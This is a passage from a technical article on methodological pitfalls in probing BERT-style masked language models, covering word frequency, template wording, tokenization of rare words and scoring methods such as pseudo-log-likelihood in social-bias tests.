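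Sentences with two blanks are a risky second context because they are both vague and unusual. In BERT's training, [MASK] replaced about 12% of tokens, but it makes up two of the five tokens in "[MASK] is a [MASK]." and two of the four in "[MASK] is [MASK].", counting the full stops. The algebra still works, but the baseline may reflect how BERT responds to an unusual sentence rather than how common "he" normally is.

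Word frequency could affect Kurita and colleagues' finding that BERT prefers male pronouns. "He" had the stronger association for 84.0% of the technology skills on one list, and for similar shares of positive and negative character traits. If the double-masked sentence pushes BERT toward the more common pronoun less than an ordinary sentence does, every attribute will lean toward "he" by the same extra amount. Their results don't rule this out, but it wouldn't affect comparisons between two attributes.

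Using a second real sentence, as Bao's method does, avoids unusual inputs. It doesn't guarantee that k is the same in both sentences, so it is still sensible to choose fillers of similar frequency. For this reason, "men" and "women" are a safer pair than "like" and "dislike".

### Round years and everyday verbs

Google PAIR's example of round birth years shows the context-free preference. Bao found the same problem when testing the 220 years from 1800 to 2019 as fillers for sentences such as "Most women entered the workforce in the year [MASK]." The years 1800, 1900 and 2000 had systematically higher probabilities than the others. A top-k list for this sentence would reflect BERT's preference for round numbers more than its associations with women's employment.

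Bao instead gave the models the same sentence about men, and for each year subtracted the log probability in the women's sentence from that in the men's. The subtraction removes whatever makes a year like 1900 a common prediction in both sentences. The two sentences' normalisers remain, but they shift all 220 differences equally, so they can't affect a trend over the years. On average across 12 models, the difference fell by 0.587 standardised units per century. Multiplying by Bao's fixed standard deviation of 1.414 gives a fall of 0.83 in log probability, so the ratio of a year's probability in the men's sentence to its probability in the women's fell by more than half per century.

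This only works if being a round number helps a year equally in both sentences. Writers tend to use round numbers when they don't know or need the exact date, so the preference may be stronger in some contexts than in others. Bao separately compared 1800, 1900 and 2000, which are all round. The ratio fell clearly between 1900 and 2000 (−0.67 standardised units) but hardly changed between 1800 and 1900 (−0.07). The twentieth-century decline therefore doesn't come from comparing round years with ordinary ones, though the single trend line hides how little the ratio changed in the nineteenth century. The models were trained on modern text, and Bao interprets the results as people's present-day beliefs about the past.

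The same bias toward frequent words helps "like" outrank "dislike" for most objects, which is why Bao compares flowers with insects instead of interpreting the two verbs for a single object. Some uses of "like" are unrelated to preference, as in "it looked like rain", and these add to its frequency. Changes in word frequency also complicate studies that compare fillers across historical periods.

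### Prompts tuned to retrieve facts

Tuning the prompt doesn't remove the bias toward common words. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *SPE*, studied prompts that use vectors instead of ordinary wording. An algorithm adjusts the vectors on known facts from Wikidata until the model gives as many correct answers as possible. Given one such prompt for Richard Wagner's field of work, BERT ranked "music" first and "opera", the more precise answer, fourth. "Music" is about 17 times as common as "opera" in general text.

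Word frequency only partly explains the ranking. For the original language of the Indian film *Baaz*, the top three predictions were "Turkish", "English" and "French", in that order, while the correct answer, "Hindi", ranked 41st. All three are more common words than "Hindi", but "English" is about 23 times as common and "Turkish" only about three times, so frequency alone would have put "English" first.

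Tuning the prompt adds a second frequency effect, from how often each answer appears in the tuning data. Among the facts about continents, 95.6% of the answers were "Antarctica" and 0.4% were "Oceania". With the tuned prompt, BERT placed the Marshall Islands in Antarctica. "Antarctica" is hardly the most common continent name in the books and Wikipedia articles BERT was trained on, so this error probably comes from the tuning data.

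Li and colleagues' remedy is to score answers in both directions. They put each of the 15 most probable answers into a reversed prompt and measure the log probability the model gives the subject, here Wagner. They multiply this by 0.8 and add it to the original log probability. Because the reversed prompts all predict the same subject, the model's context-free preference for that subject is the same for all 15 candidates, and its preferences among the candidates don't affect the reversed score. "Opera" then outranked "music", and "Hindi" came first.

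With the smaller BERT, the new method's first answer was correct 50.3% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the earlier tuning method. The new method scored 48.7% when it considered only one candidate and had nothing to reorder, so reordering added 1.6 points. Its answers were also rarer words than those of most other methods, which isn't always an advantage. For the question of what a river is a subclass of, it ranked "tributary" above "river", the correct answer in the answer key.

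### Rare words in the context

The cue word, the word in the context whose associations a researcher wants to study, can also be common or rare. While a rare filler starts with a low score in every sentence, a rare cue word makes h(c) less informative, because the model had few examples from which to learn what the word implies.

In *Rare Words*, Schick (2019) reports that BERT's top predictions for "A lime is a" were "lime", "lemon" and "fruit", but for "A kumquat is a" they were "noun", "horse" and "dog". For a bicycle, the predictions were "motorcycle" and "bike", and for a unicycle they were "structure", "unit" and "chain".

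To test this systematically, Schick took cue words and their correct answers from WordNet and counted how often each cue word occurs in a Wikipedia corpus of nearly a billion words. All the correct answers were single tokens in BERT's vocabulary, so any difference in scores had to come from the cue words or their sentences. Each cue word's score is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct answer, or 0 if none appears in the top 100, using whichever of several sentence patterns gave the best result for that word. The table shows the average scores for the smaller BERT.

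| What BERT had to name | Cue word occurs under 10 times | 10 to 99 times | 100 times or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its opposite | 0.149 | 0.089 | 0.390 |
| A category it belongs to | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.416 |
| Something else in the same category | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.294 |

The number of acceptable answers per cue word was about the same in all three frequency groups, so common words didn't score higher because they had more acceptable answers. The dip for opposites in the middle column may be due to chance, since the rarest group has only 41 words and the middle one has 59. The larger BERT scored higher but showed a similar gap between rare and common words.

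When BERT had to name something else in the same category as a cue word, the highest-ranked correct answer for cue words with up to 256 occurrences was most often between 64th and 128th. For more common cue words, it was in the top 16 more than half the time. A list of the top ten fillers for a rare word will therefore often contain no correct answer.

Rarity has at least two effects that are hard to separate. BERT is trained on fewer examples of the word, and its tokenizer usually splits the word into pieces. Schick gave BERT a new vector for each rare word, computed from the word's spelling and from Wikipedia sentences that contain it. For words with fewer than 10 occurrences, the score for opposites rose from 0.149 to 0.449, while the score for categories rose only from 0.276 to 0.300. Spelling helps identify the opposite of a word like "unaccessible" but gives little indication that a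 kumquat is a fruit.

A related experiment on category names is harder to interpret. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) asked BERT to name the category of 576 nouns with only one meaning. According to Cao and colleagues, accuracy was 68% for singular nouns and 44% for plural ones. Plural nouns are often rarer than singular ones, but the answer presumably has to be plural too, and a plural answer may have a lower context-free preference. In the singular sentences, Ravichander and colleagues also chose "a" or "an" to match the correct answer, a hint that would be missing before a plural answer, which needs no article. The drop shows that BERT can name a category for "robin" without giving the same answer for "robins", but it doesn't isolate the effect of the cue word's frequency.

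The twofold contrast cancels the model's fixed preference for each filler, but it doesn't correct for rare cue words, because it can't restore information that h(c) lacks. Suppose the log ratio of "like" to "dislike" is 5 for familiar flowers and 3 for insects, as in the invented example, and 4 for any word the model can't interpret. If half of the flower names are that rare, the average for flowers falls to 4.5, and the contrast with insects shrinks from 2 to 1.5. The attitude toward flowers would appear weaker, although the predictions for familiar flowers hadn't changed.

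Word frequency matters most when one list's words are more common than the other's, as may happen with first names. Only five of the African American names in Kurita and colleagues' comparison were in BERT's vocabulary, which mostly leaves out rarer words. Bao cites evidence that word embeddings place frequent words closer to positive words and rare ones closer to negative words. If masked models do the same, a comparison of common European American names with rarer African American ones would partly measure how common the names are. Researchers can reduce this risk by matching the two lists for frequency in the training text, or by checking whether the difference remains among names that are about equally common.

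## How the wording of the sentence changes the answer

BERT can produce very different lists of fillers for two sentences that mean almost the same thing to a reader. Some of the causes are mechanical and easy to reproduce, but others are harder to notice and can reverse the result of a study.

### Full stops, articles and plurals

The easiest mistake is to leave out the final full stop. rOpenSci's *Using a Bert model to get the predictability of words*, a guide to a software package, gives the smaller BERT the proverb "The apple doesn't fall far from the [MASK]" with and without the full stop. The table converts the guide's log probabilities into percentages.

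| Rank | No full stop after the blank | Probability | Full stop after the blank | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full stop | 94.4% | tree | 50.1% |
| 2 | semicolon | 4.0% | ground | 13.8% |
| 3 | exclamation mark | 0.8% | sky | 11.9% |
| 4 | question mark | 0.5% | table | 1.8% |
| 5 | ellipsis | 0.04% | floor | 1.3% |

If nothing follows the blank, the missing token is the last one in the text, which in books and encyclopedias is nearly always a punctuation mark. Without a full stop after the blank, "tree" ranks seventh, at 0.016%. Adding the full stop makes it about 3,200 times as probable. A second blank in place of the full stop works almost as well, giving "tree" 48% in the first blank and a full stop 94% in the second. *What BERT is not* puts a full stop after every blank to favour a single word over the start of a longer phrase.

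An "a" or "an" before the blank can exclude words that start with the wrong sound. In *What BERT is not*, the larger BERT's top five predictions for "A hammer is a" are "hammer", "tool", "weapon", "nail" and "device". For "A hammer is an", they are "object", "instrument", "axe", "implement" and "explosive". "Tool" and "instrument" are both good answers, but each appears in only one list. BERT rarely breaks the a/an rule, though it did complete "An ant is not a" with "ant".

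Ravichander and colleagues matched the article to the correct answer. Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, instead always used "a" in their basic test of category names, which made it hard for BERT to guess "animal" or "instrument". When they averaged the predictions for "a", "an" and "a type of", the share of exactly correct first answers barely changed, from 30.3% to 29.8%. But the share that WordNet accepts as some category of the word, not counting answers that repeated the word, rose from 46.6% to 53.0%. Cao and colleagues run every sentence with both articles and merge the results. Bao's occupation sentences avoid the problem because the blank comes first, as in "[MASK] works as a nurse."

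The link between article and sound also appears in left-to-right models, which have to produce the article before the noun. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) finds that information about the noun's sound has a causal effect on which article these models produce.

Switching from singular to plural changes the list too, and which form works better depends on the question. Ravichander and colleagues had BERT choose among nine categories. It picked "vehicle" for "A car is a" but "trees" for "cars are". BERT got the plural right for only about half of the nouns it got right in the singular. For typical properties, the plural generally works better. Apidianaki and Garí Soler suggest that plural sentences are more natural, noting that "apples are red" occurs 919 times in Google's collection of web text, compared with 278 for "an apple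 is red".

Larger changes in wording have larger effects. Hanna and Mareček tested the smaller BERT on 863 words from 25 categories. The table uses "apple" as the example word.

| Sentence | First answer correct | Correct if repeats of "apple" don't count |
|---|---|---|
| An apple is a type of [MASK]. | 16.2% | 31.4% |
| An apple is a [MASK]. | 30.3% | 38.7% |
| My favorite [MASK] is an apple. | 35.7% | 35.7% |
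| a [MASK], such as an apple | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| An apple is a [MASK]. So is a pear. | 51.7% | 57.4% |

The "type of" sentence states the relation most explicitly but does worst, probably because it is rarer in ordinary text. Much of its deficit comes from BERT repeating the word, since "an apple is a type of apple" is uninformative rather than absurd. But BERT also proposed "wine", "coffee" and "grape" as categories for "mauve". The "such as" sentence gives much better evidence that BERT has learned what a category is, though someone who read only the "mauve" answers might conclude that it hasn't.

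Wording also affects how well BERT seems to handle negation. *What BERT is not* reports that in plain sentences such as "A robin is not a [MASK].", both sizes of BERT preferred the false word to the true one every time. In negated sentences written to sound natural, the smaller version preferred the true word in 87.5% of cases and the larger in 100%, but both scored zero on a matching set of less natural negated sentences. The percentages are all multiples of 12.5, which suggests there were only eight sentences of each kind, and BERT still failed on some of the natural ones. In one pair, it predicted that a fast-food dinner both was and wasn't a romantic first date. Still, short factual statements like Kassner and Schütze's may well show BERT's handling of negation at its worst.

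### Rewording a test for bias

These effects can change a whole study's conclusion. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) used Kurita and colleagues' association score and their template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE].", whose attributes are positive and negative character traits. They wrote four other versions with similar meanings and had a small group of specialists vote on whether to keep them. Using the smaller RoBERTa, they then counted the traits that scored above zero, meaning a stronger association with male words than female ones.

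| Wording | Positive traits that lean male | Negative traits that lean male |
|---|---|---|
| "is" (original) | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| "was" | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| "can be described as" | 6.09% | 2.74% |
| Average of the four new versions | 52.50% | 55.27% |

A researcher who used only "is" would report that RoBERTa associates most traits with women, but using only "was" would reverse that finding. By subtraction, the two new versions not shown average about 69% for positive traits and 74% for negative ones. The standard deviation across the new versions is 34.5 percentage points for positive traits and 36.8 for negative ones, larger than the original percentages. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that a single template does not reliably show what a model associates with each gender.

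The baseline in Kurita and colleagues' score uses the same verb, so it should have cancelled any general effect of the past tense on the probability of "he". Such a large swing adds to the doubts about baseline sentences with two blanks.

For all three wordings, the percentages for positive and negative traits differ by less than 5 points, so none of these results suggests a stereotype about good or bad traits in particular. The two percentages are also close in Kurita and colleagues' own results for BERT.

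Rewording can also change the results of tests for fine-tuned models. Seshadri and colleagues reworded seven templates from a test for gender bias in sentiment analysis. Of the 40 new versions, 13 led to a different conclusion about bias. The original bias disappeared in nine, a new bias appeared in three, and the bias reversed direction in one.

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, examined how such choices affect comparisons between models. In the Winogender benchmark, a system has to decide whether a pronoun refers to one person or another, such as an engineer or a client. The bias score is the percentage of sentences for which the answer changes with the pronoun's gender. On the original sentences, a system based on SpanBERT looked less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. The order reversed when the researchers added a clause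 such as "who just returned from the beach" after the second person, or an adjective before the occupation.

The second benchmark tests whether a system wrongly infers someone's gender from their occupation. Negating the verbs reduced the measured bias of one older system from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its rank relative to a RoBERTa model. Even without rewording, the relative ranking of some systems varied when Selvam and colleagues used random samples of a tenth of the occupations.

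Negating a sentence is a harsher change than adding an adjective because many models handle negation badly. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) describes BERT models that gave "men" the higher probability both in a sentence about a profession and in its negation. A benchmark that contains negated sentences may therefore count a failure to process "not" as bias. Selvam and colleagues make the more general point that bias scores also include errors unrelated to gender.

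### How the order can hold while the scores move

Bao's results look much more stable. Bao used Cronbach's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing, to check whether the four occupation templates agree. It is 1 when all versions of a test give matching results and close to 0 when their results are unrelated. Alpha was 0.83 overall for occupations, and between 0.80 and 0.98 for individual models. For the androgynous first names, it was 0.91 overall.

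Alpha rises with the number of templates, so these figures can overstate how closely the templates agree. If four templates have about the same spread of scores, an alpha of 0.83 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.55 between pairs. Averaging over the 12 models removed much of the remaining disagreement, and the correlation with the real share of male workers was then between 0.70 and 0.75 for all four templates. For the smaller RoBERTa, the model Seshadri and colleagues tested, alpha was 0.93 and the correlation with the real share was 0.80 for every template.

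The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Seshadri and colleagues count how many scores are above zero. If a new wording adds the same amount to every score, that count can change completely, but alpha stays the same, as a correlation would. The scores in this table are invented.

| Trait | "is" | "was" | "can be described as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| patient | −0.9 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
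| honest | −0.6 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| cheerful | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| stubborn | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| bold | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Share above zero | 20% | 60% | 0% |

Using "was" in the sentence adds 0.5 to every score, and using "can be described as" subtracts 0.4. The traits stay in the same order with the same gaps between them, so "bold" always leans more male than "patient". The share of scores above zero changes so much because most scores are close to zero. Bao standardises the scores separately for each model and template, which removes any such shift before averaging.

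Neither study tested this explanation, which is an inference. Seshadri and colleagues mainly report percentages rather than scores for individual traits, and Bao's four templates are all in the present tense and concern occupations or names. Part of the explanation follows from the formula, because a misleading baseline shifts all the scores for a given wording equally. It is unknown whether the rest of the score also shifts evenly. The percentages for positive and negative traits rose and fell together, as expected under this explanation, but that could also happen if each wording scrambled the order of the traits within both lists. Correlating the individual traits' scores across the five wordings would settle the question.

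Another result suggests that a model can lean toward one gender for traits in general. In the larger RoBERTa, Shrestha and colleagues found that words such as "patient" and "peaceful" leaned toward women by 1.00 on the log scale. When they added the opposites of these words, with the signs of their scores reversed, the lean fell to 0.08 because the opposites leaned toward women too. If RoBERTa linked calmness specifically with women, the opposites should have leaned toward men, and the combined figure should have stayed high. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that sentences with negative traits are more common in RoBERTa's training text, but a general lean toward women for any trait would also produce this pattern.

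If wording mostly shifts all the scores together, rewording should affect comparisons between items less than judgments about single items. Bao's study of career and family stereotypes offers some support for this. It used nine pairs of phrases, including "lead teams" with "raise children", and "go to office" with "stay at home". All nine pairs linked men more with the career phrase, but the effect size varied with the phrases, from 0.81 to 1.32.

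### Allowing for differences between templates

A researcher could also use several templates and allow for the differences between them statistically. Shrestha and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2025, using a mixed-effects model:

association score = constant + b × gender + template effect + word effect + error

The coefficient b is the average difference between the scores of male and female words. It is positive when the association with men is stronger. The template effect is an adjustment for each template, and the word effect is an adjustment for each trait or occupation. The model treats both kinds of adjustment as random samples from larger populations, because the researcher wants to know about sentences and words in general, not just those on the list.

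Shrestha and colleagues also give more weight to sentences that the model finds more predictable. They hide each word in turn and combine the model's probabilities for the original words into a measure called pseudo-perplexity, which is lower for more predictable sentences. Each sentence's weight is 1 divided by its pseudo-perplexity. For the larger BERT, "She is a considerate person" has a pseudo-perplexity of 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" has one of 13.8, so the first counts nearly eight times as much.

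If gender explains less than 1% of the variation in the scores, they treat the model as unbiased even when the difference is statistically significant. The table gives the full results of their two reanalyses, both run on the smaller BERT. The occupations come from a 2020 study by Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, and the nouns from a 2022 study by Limisiewicz and Mareček.

| Words tested | Original difference | New difference | Variation explained by gender |
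|---|---|---|---|
| 20 occupations with a balanced workforce | 0.40 | 0.41 | 13% |
| 20 mostly female occupations | −1.18 | −0.83 | 24% |
| 20 mostly male occupations | 0.99 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 104 gender-neutral nouns | 0.35 | 0.40 | 6% |

The last column adds the most information. Gender explains twice as much of the variation for balanced occupations as for gender-neutral nouns, although the two groups have almost the same difference. The differences mostly changed little, which is unsurprising because adjusting for each template's average leaves the gender difference unchanged if every template appears equally often with male and female words. The larger change for mostly female occupations therefore probably comes from the weights.

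Weighting sentences by naturalness makes sense if the goal is to describe the model's behaviour on ordinary text. Shrestha and colleagues grouped sentences about conscientiousness by their pseudo-perplexity in the larger RoBERTa, in steps of 5. They found significant bias in all four groups below 20 and rarely above that, but the groups with low pseudo-perplexity also contain more sentences, which makes a difference of the same size easier to detect. The weights may also depend on the associations under study, since a sentence that fits a stereotype is likely to be more predictable than one that doesn't.

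The method doesn't fully deal with the problem Seshadri and colleagues found. Its template effect raises or lowers the scores of male and female words together, but switching from "is" to "was" changed the difference between them. The equation has only one b, which makes this difference the same in every template. Giving each template its own gender difference (a random slope) would address this and usually produce a wider margin of error, but with only six templates, the estimate of how much the difference varies would be rough.

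Statistical adjustment can't establish whether the templates measure the same thing. Shrestha and colleagues used six templates. Four contain the word "personality", as in "my father possesses a cautious personality", and the other two don't, as in "my father is a cautious person". The table shows the larger BERT's estimated gender difference for four groups of traits.

| Traits | Two templates without "personality" | Four templates with "personality" | All six |
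|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.49 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Emotional stability | 2.50 | 0.28 | 1.01 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Openness | 1.69 | −0.22 | 0.35 |

For empathy, a difference of 2.49 means that the trait words raise the probability of male words about 12 times as much as that of female words. With "personality" in the sentence, the factor is only 1.07. Combining all six templates gives a factor of 2.7, which is a poor summary of both the templates with "personality" and those without it.

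Shrestha and colleagues included "personality" to make the intended meaning clearer, because a word like "clean" can describe either character or physical cleanliness. If that is why the results differ, the templates with "personality" are better measures of how BERT associates character with gender. But three of those four templates also contain a pronoun such as "his" or "her", which has to be hidden along with the gendered noun. The extra blank leaves BERT with less context and might weaken any association. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding "personality" to a sentence without such a pronoun, or by reporting the fourth template's results separately.

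Nearly all the evidence on wording comes from masked models released between 2018 and 2021. ModernBERT and other masked models released since 2024 learned from much more text, which may make their predictions less sensitive to small changes in wording, but comparable tests are hard to find. Shrestha and colleagues tried their method on Llama 3.1, a left-to-right model with 8 billion parameters, and found no significant difference between men and women. Repeating Seshadri and colleagues' experiment on a newer masked model would require only five sentences and a list of traits.

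## Words the vocabulary lacks or splits

BERT fills each blank with one token from its vocabulary, so a word without an entry can't appear in the ranking, however strong the association. The smaller BERT has no entry for "souvenir" and splits it into "so", "##uven" and "##ir", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. For "The traveler lost the [MASK].", the ranking might include "ticket" but never "souvenir". At most, "so" would rank a little higher, and a reader would take it for the ordinary word.

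Kauf and Ivanova found that BERT splits 8% of the words in two large English collections, and 19.6% of those in a set of short sentences about events. A word can also seem to be missing when it isn't. In RoBERTa, the space before a word is part of the token, so "nurse" mid-sentence and "nurse" at the start of a text are different vocabulary entries. Bao's software adds the space automatically, but someone looking up the word by hand can easily read the wrong probability.

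### Which words are missing

Vocabularies favour frequent words, so the words they lack tend to be rarer ones. *Tokenization Matters* (2023) reports that a tokenization method similar to BERT's keeps "he" and "she" whole but splits most neopronouns (newer gender-neutral pronouns such as "xe").

First names show the same pattern. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) ran 5,748 names from US voter files through BERT's tokenizer. White names and male names were the most likely to be single tokens. A study that keeps only single-token names will therefore lose more Black, Hispanic and Asian names than white ones, and those that remain will be unusually common.

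Kurita and colleagues had only five African American names left for the cosine test, so they removed European American names at random to make the lists equally long. To check whether this affected the results, they ran the test with the shortened lists on GloVe, a set of word embeddings that had shown a significant effect with the full lists. The effect size fell from 1.41 to 1.01 and was no longer significant. For their own score, they replaced the names with "black" and "white", as in "the black person is". Both words are in the vocabulary, but an explicit racial label may have different associations from a first name.

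The vocabularies of several of Bao's 12 models, including RoBERTa and ALBERT, also lack some nineteenth-century years, and Bao dropped the missing values. The early part of the trend in women's employment therefore rests on fewer models than the later part. Bao's analysis also assumes that all the models have the same trend.

### Moving the word or giving it a new token

Researchers can often avoid the problem by putting the rare word in the context. Bao tested all 32 names from each group with sentences such as "I [MASK] Lakisha.", where the fillers "like" and "dislike" are single tokens. The twofold contrast still works, but a rare name in the context causes the same difficulty as "kumquat" does.

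The number of pieces a name is split into may also affect the result. An and Rudinger gave a fine-tuned BERT multiple-choice questions about social situations, changing only the name. For each of 686 names, they recorded how often wrong answers containing particular words, such as "violent", misled the model. They then used these records to predict which of two groups a name came from. Accuracy was close to 100% for almost all pairs of groups, compared with about 50% for guessing, even when the groups had the same race and gender and differed only in the number of pieces. They didn't match the names for frequency, though, so rarity could explain some of this effect. Race also made a difference among names with the same number of pieces, so splitting can't explain all the group differences.

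Bao's software can instead add a token for the missing word. By default, the new token's vector is the average of the vectors of its pieces, but users can change the weights. With one setting, the vector for "individualism" is two thirds of the vector for "individual" plus one third of the vector for "##ism".

BERT's scores are sums of products, so averaging the vectors also averages the scores (apart from the separate bias b_w for each token). In a twofold contrast, "individualism" would get two thirds of the association of "individual" plus one third of that of "##ism". This may be an acceptable approximation for a word whose parts reflect its meaning. For "souvenir", whose parts are unrelated to its meaning, it would only measure how well "so", "##uven" and "##ir" each fit the blank.

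Feng, Tang and colleagues (*Pretraining without Wordpieces*, 2022) trained a BERT-style model with a vocabulary of whole words. This avoids splitting words but requires a new model, so it can't show what an existing one has learned.

### Using several blanks

A word split into three pieces can fill three blanks, but BERT predicts each blank separately and gives no probability for the combination. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) uses BERT to predict several hidden words at once, so it has to assume that the blanks are independent.

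Suppose "They flew to" is followed by "San Francisco" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. With two blanks, a perfect model would give "San" and "Los" 50% each in the first, and "Francisco" and "Angeles" 50% each in the second. Multiplying the probabilities gives each real city 25%, but also gives 25% to "San Angeles", which never occurs.

The researcher also has to choose the number of blanks in advance, which reveals how many pieces the word has. StereoSet, a test of social bias, compares a model's scores for a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical word in the same gap. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) found in *Unmasking the Mask* that BERT splits the two words into the same number of pieces in only 1,298 of 2,106 cases. In the other 38%, the two words need different numbers of blanks, and the word with more pieces usually gets a lower product because it has more probabilities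 to multiply.

### Hiding one token at a time

Pseudo-log-likelihood, the sum behind Shrestha and colleagues' pseudo-perplexity, scores a whole sentence, including any split words. It adds up the log probabilities of the original tokens, each hidden in turn:

PLL(S) = Σ_t log P(s_t | all the other tokens in S)

*Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) used this scoring method to choose between candidate transcripts and translations. The method also works well for judging grammar. On 67,000 pairs of sentences in which only one is acceptable, the smaller BERT gave the acceptable sentence a higher score 84.2% of the time. A GPT-2 model with three times as many parameters did so 82.6% of the time.

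Pseudo-log-likelihood measures how well the tokens fit together, which can differ greatly from how probable they are. Salazar and colleagues scored "San Francisco" with GPT-2 and the larger RoBERTa. GPT-2 gave "San" a log probability of −7.749 and "Francisco" −0.944 after it, for a total of −8.693, or a probability of about 0.02%. RoBERTa gave "San" −0.006 when "Francisco" was visible and "Francisco" −1.000 when "San" was visible. The total of −1.006 would correspond to 37%. Salazar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a good transcript shouldn't lose points for containing a rare name, but it is a serious flaw for measuring associations.

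Kauf and Ivanova showed that the same thing happens inside split words. "Souvenir" may be a surprising word in a sentence, but "so" is easy to guess when "##uven" and "##ir" are visible. Their correction hides the token being predicted and all later pieces of the same word. They also tested a stricter version that hides the whole word while predicting each piece. The table shows the three methods for the sentence "The traveler lost the souvenir," with invented probabilities.

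| Token to predict | Only this token hidden | Later pieces hidden too | Whole word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ##uven | 95% | 20% | 1% |
| ##ir | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| Product | 85% | 0.02% | 0.00001% |
| Sum of logs | −0.17 | −8.53 | −16.12 |

If "ticket", a single token, has a probability of 2% in the same place, the original method makes "souvenir" 42 times as probable as "ticket". With the correction, "ticket" is about 100 times as probable as "souvenir". The correction multiplies the probability of the first piece by that of the second given the first, and then by that of the third given both, which is the ordinary rule for a sequence. Hiding the whole word gives the ending too low a probability, because a reader who has seen "souven" doesn't need to guess the ending from the rest of the sentence.

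In Kauf and Ivanova's short sentences, the original method gave higher scores on average to sentences with more tokens, although longer sentences should be less probable. The correction reversed this and made BERT's scores correlate more strongly with word frequencies and with GPT-2's scores. Hiding the whole word gave slightly weaker correlations with both than the correction did. On the grammar test, the correction raised the smaller BERT's accuracy only from 84.2% to 84.7%, and the smaller RoBERTa's from 85.4% to 86.7%. The correction matters most when the text contains many split words.

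The correction stops at the end of a word, so "San Francisco" would still get its inflated score. The number of blanks also still reveals how many pieces a word has. "Souvenir" gets its first probability from a sentence with three blanks and "ticket" from a sentence with one, so their normalisers differ and no longer cancel exactly in a twofold contrast. BERT may also be biased against split words. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) compared strings that barely made it into a vocabulary with strings that barely missed it, and found that models give a string significantly more probability when it is a single token. Most of the models were small and trained on English, and it isn't clear how large the effect is in BERT.

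Later papers handle split words in different ways. *CardioLM* (2026), which presents models for heart medicine, reports both the original and the corrected score, because the original may wrongly favour general-purpose models over specialised ones. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) tries hiding either one token or six in a row and keeps the better result for each task, which will tend to inflate the model's scores. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that the standard evaluation for BabyLM, a project on training models with little text, still hides one piece at a time.

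### Scoring with nothing hidden

Kaneko and Bollegala proposed leaving the whole sentence visible. Their score, All Unmasked Likelihood, is the average log probability that the model gives to each token at its own position:

AUL(S) = (1 / number of tokens) × Σ_t log P(s_t | S)

They argue that hiding a word removes information, changes the context for every prediction, and makes the model wrong so often that its probabilities are unreliable. Most applications also give the model complete sentences. On CrowS-Pairs, another bias test built from pairs of sentences, BERT correctly predicted 63% of the words shared by both sentences in a pair when one token was hidden at a time. With nothing hidden, it predicted 83% of all tokens correctly.

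BERT doesn't get 100%, even though the answer is in the input, because its training replaced some words with random ones, so it learned not to simply copy visible words. Salazar and colleagues had already found that unmasked scores are useful. Using them to choose between speech transcripts reduced the error rate from 7.17% to 5.79%, though masked scores from the same BERT reduced it to 4.37%.

The higher accuracy is weak evidence that the new score measures bias better, because a model can get most tokens right by copying. When Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the words, RoBERTa still predicted 81% of the tokens correctly, compared with almost 100% in normal sentences. They emphasise the drop, which shows some sensitivity to meaning, but RoBERTa can't have relied much on the meaning of the sentence to predict the 81%.

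On CrowS-Pairs, BERT preferred the stereotypical sentence in 58.6% of pairs under the original masked score and 52.9% under the new one, where 50% means no preference. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that masked scores exaggerate bias. The lower figure could also mean that the new score is less sensitive, because the rest of the sentence has little effect on the prediction when the model can already see the word. However, the new score agreed better with human judgments of which pairs express a bias.

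### What recent bias tests score

Pseudo-log-likelihood remains common in bias tests. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) uses it, as does *AfriStereo* (2025) for the one masked model in its comparison. The software package *FairLangProc* offers both the CrowS-Pairs score and Kaneko and Bollegala's alternative.

*Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (Strazda and Spanakis, 2025) adapts the CrowS-Pairs test to 1,463 Dutch sentence pairs and keeps its original scoring. In a pair such as "They were the only seniors at the waterpark" and the same sentence about teenagers, the method hides only the shared words, one token at a time. The model never has to predict "seniors" or "teenagers", so the score doesn't directly depend on how common those words are or whether the tokenizer splits them. But if the tokenizer splits the shared word that carries the stereotype, the model can easily predict each hidden piece from the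 visible ones in both sentences, and the score may barely reflect the association.

*AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tests stereotypes about communities in the Indian state of Goa. It uses Kauf and Ivanova's correction because tokenizers are likely to split names such as "Tarvotti" and "Mundkar". But its formula adds up the scores of all the words, including the community's name, so a model may give "Many Chardo own ancestral houses" a higher score than the same sentence about Gaudas just because "Chardo" is the more common name. In English, models trained on more Indian text showed more bias about groups known throughout India than about groups known mainly in Goa. Barbosa and colleagues attribute this to associations learned from text about India as a whole, but differences in how common the names are could produce a similar pattern. Scoring only the shared words, with the correction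 for any that are split, would help separate the two explanations.

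## Comparing bodies of text by running them through one model

In most of the tests so far, researchers wrote sentences to learn about a model. They can also compare two bodies of text by taking real sentences from both, hiding a word in each sentence, and having one model fill all the blanks. The model's vocabulary, training and context-free preferences are the same for both, so any difference in the fillers must come from the sentences. Identifying which feature of the sentences causes the difference is much harder.

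### Immigrants in congressional speeches

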